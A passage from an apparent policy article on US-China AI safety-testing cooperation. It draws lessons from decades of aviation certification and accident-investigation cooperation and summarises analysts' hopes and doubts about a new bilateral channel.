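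Mutual recognition of safety tests would also be of little use to the United States and China at present. Federal testing of frontier models is voluntary in the United States, so a Chinese certificate would not exempt a company from any compulsory federal test. In China, officials run their own tests before they accept a filing, and these tests cover political content. Mutual recognition would make more sense once both governments required a similar test for the same danger.

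### What happened with aircraft

Aviation shows how long it can take countries to accept each other's safety approvals. China and the United States signed an aviation safety agreement in 2005. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then observed how its Chinese counterpart certified the ARJ21, a Chinese regional jet, as a possible step towards accepting Chinese approvals. China certified the aircraft in December 2014, but the FAA never issued its own certificate. The two authorities did not put detailed procedures for relying on each other's approvals into effect until 2017, twelve years after the agreement.

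Although China recognised American approvals, each side kept the right to make its own decisions, and Chinese officials did not have to accept an approval they doubted. On 11 March 2019, the day after a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed, China grounded the model. The FAA followed two days later. The FAA cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020, and China did so in December 2021.

China and the United States continued to cooperate on accident investigations even when relations were poor. After a Boeing 737-800 crashed in southern China in March 2022, American investigators helped extract data from the flight recorders at their laboratory in Washington. International aviation rules gave them a role because an American company had designed the aircraft. But three years after the crash, Chinese authorities had still not published a final report.

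AI has no rules like aviation's on who may join an investigation. The commercial incentives are also weaker. China wanted to buy American aircraft and sell its own abroad, but the leading American chatbots are not sold in China. The aviation record therefore supports starting with incident reports and leaving mutual recognition until the 2030s, unless an accident makes it more urgent.

### Hopes and doubts

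Xiao, one of the more hopeful analysts, believes the main obstacles are political rather than technical, and sees room for agreement on test methods, incident reports and responsible releases. Wang Zichen, of the Beijing think tank Center for China and Globalization, told the Associated Press after the September summit that the emphasis on working-level contacts could make stability more lasting, as ABC News reports.

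Sheehan expected little from a hotline or a grand bargain when the talks restarted. In the same ChinaTalk interview, the former White House official Julian Gewirtz doubted that two presidents could discuss testing in much detail. Semafor reported after the May summit that some critics believed a dialogue could backfire, and that the debate did not divide neatly along party lines.

Xiao and Sheehan both want regular technical talks on testing and disagree mainly about the likely results. Events up to early December fit Sheehan's expectations better. The leaders announced a channel, but the public still doesn't know which incidents it covers, and no testing body has an announced role in it. Xiao had also advised both governments to avoid new technology restrictions just before a dialogue, but the Commerce Department did not follow this advice when it issued its chip rules.
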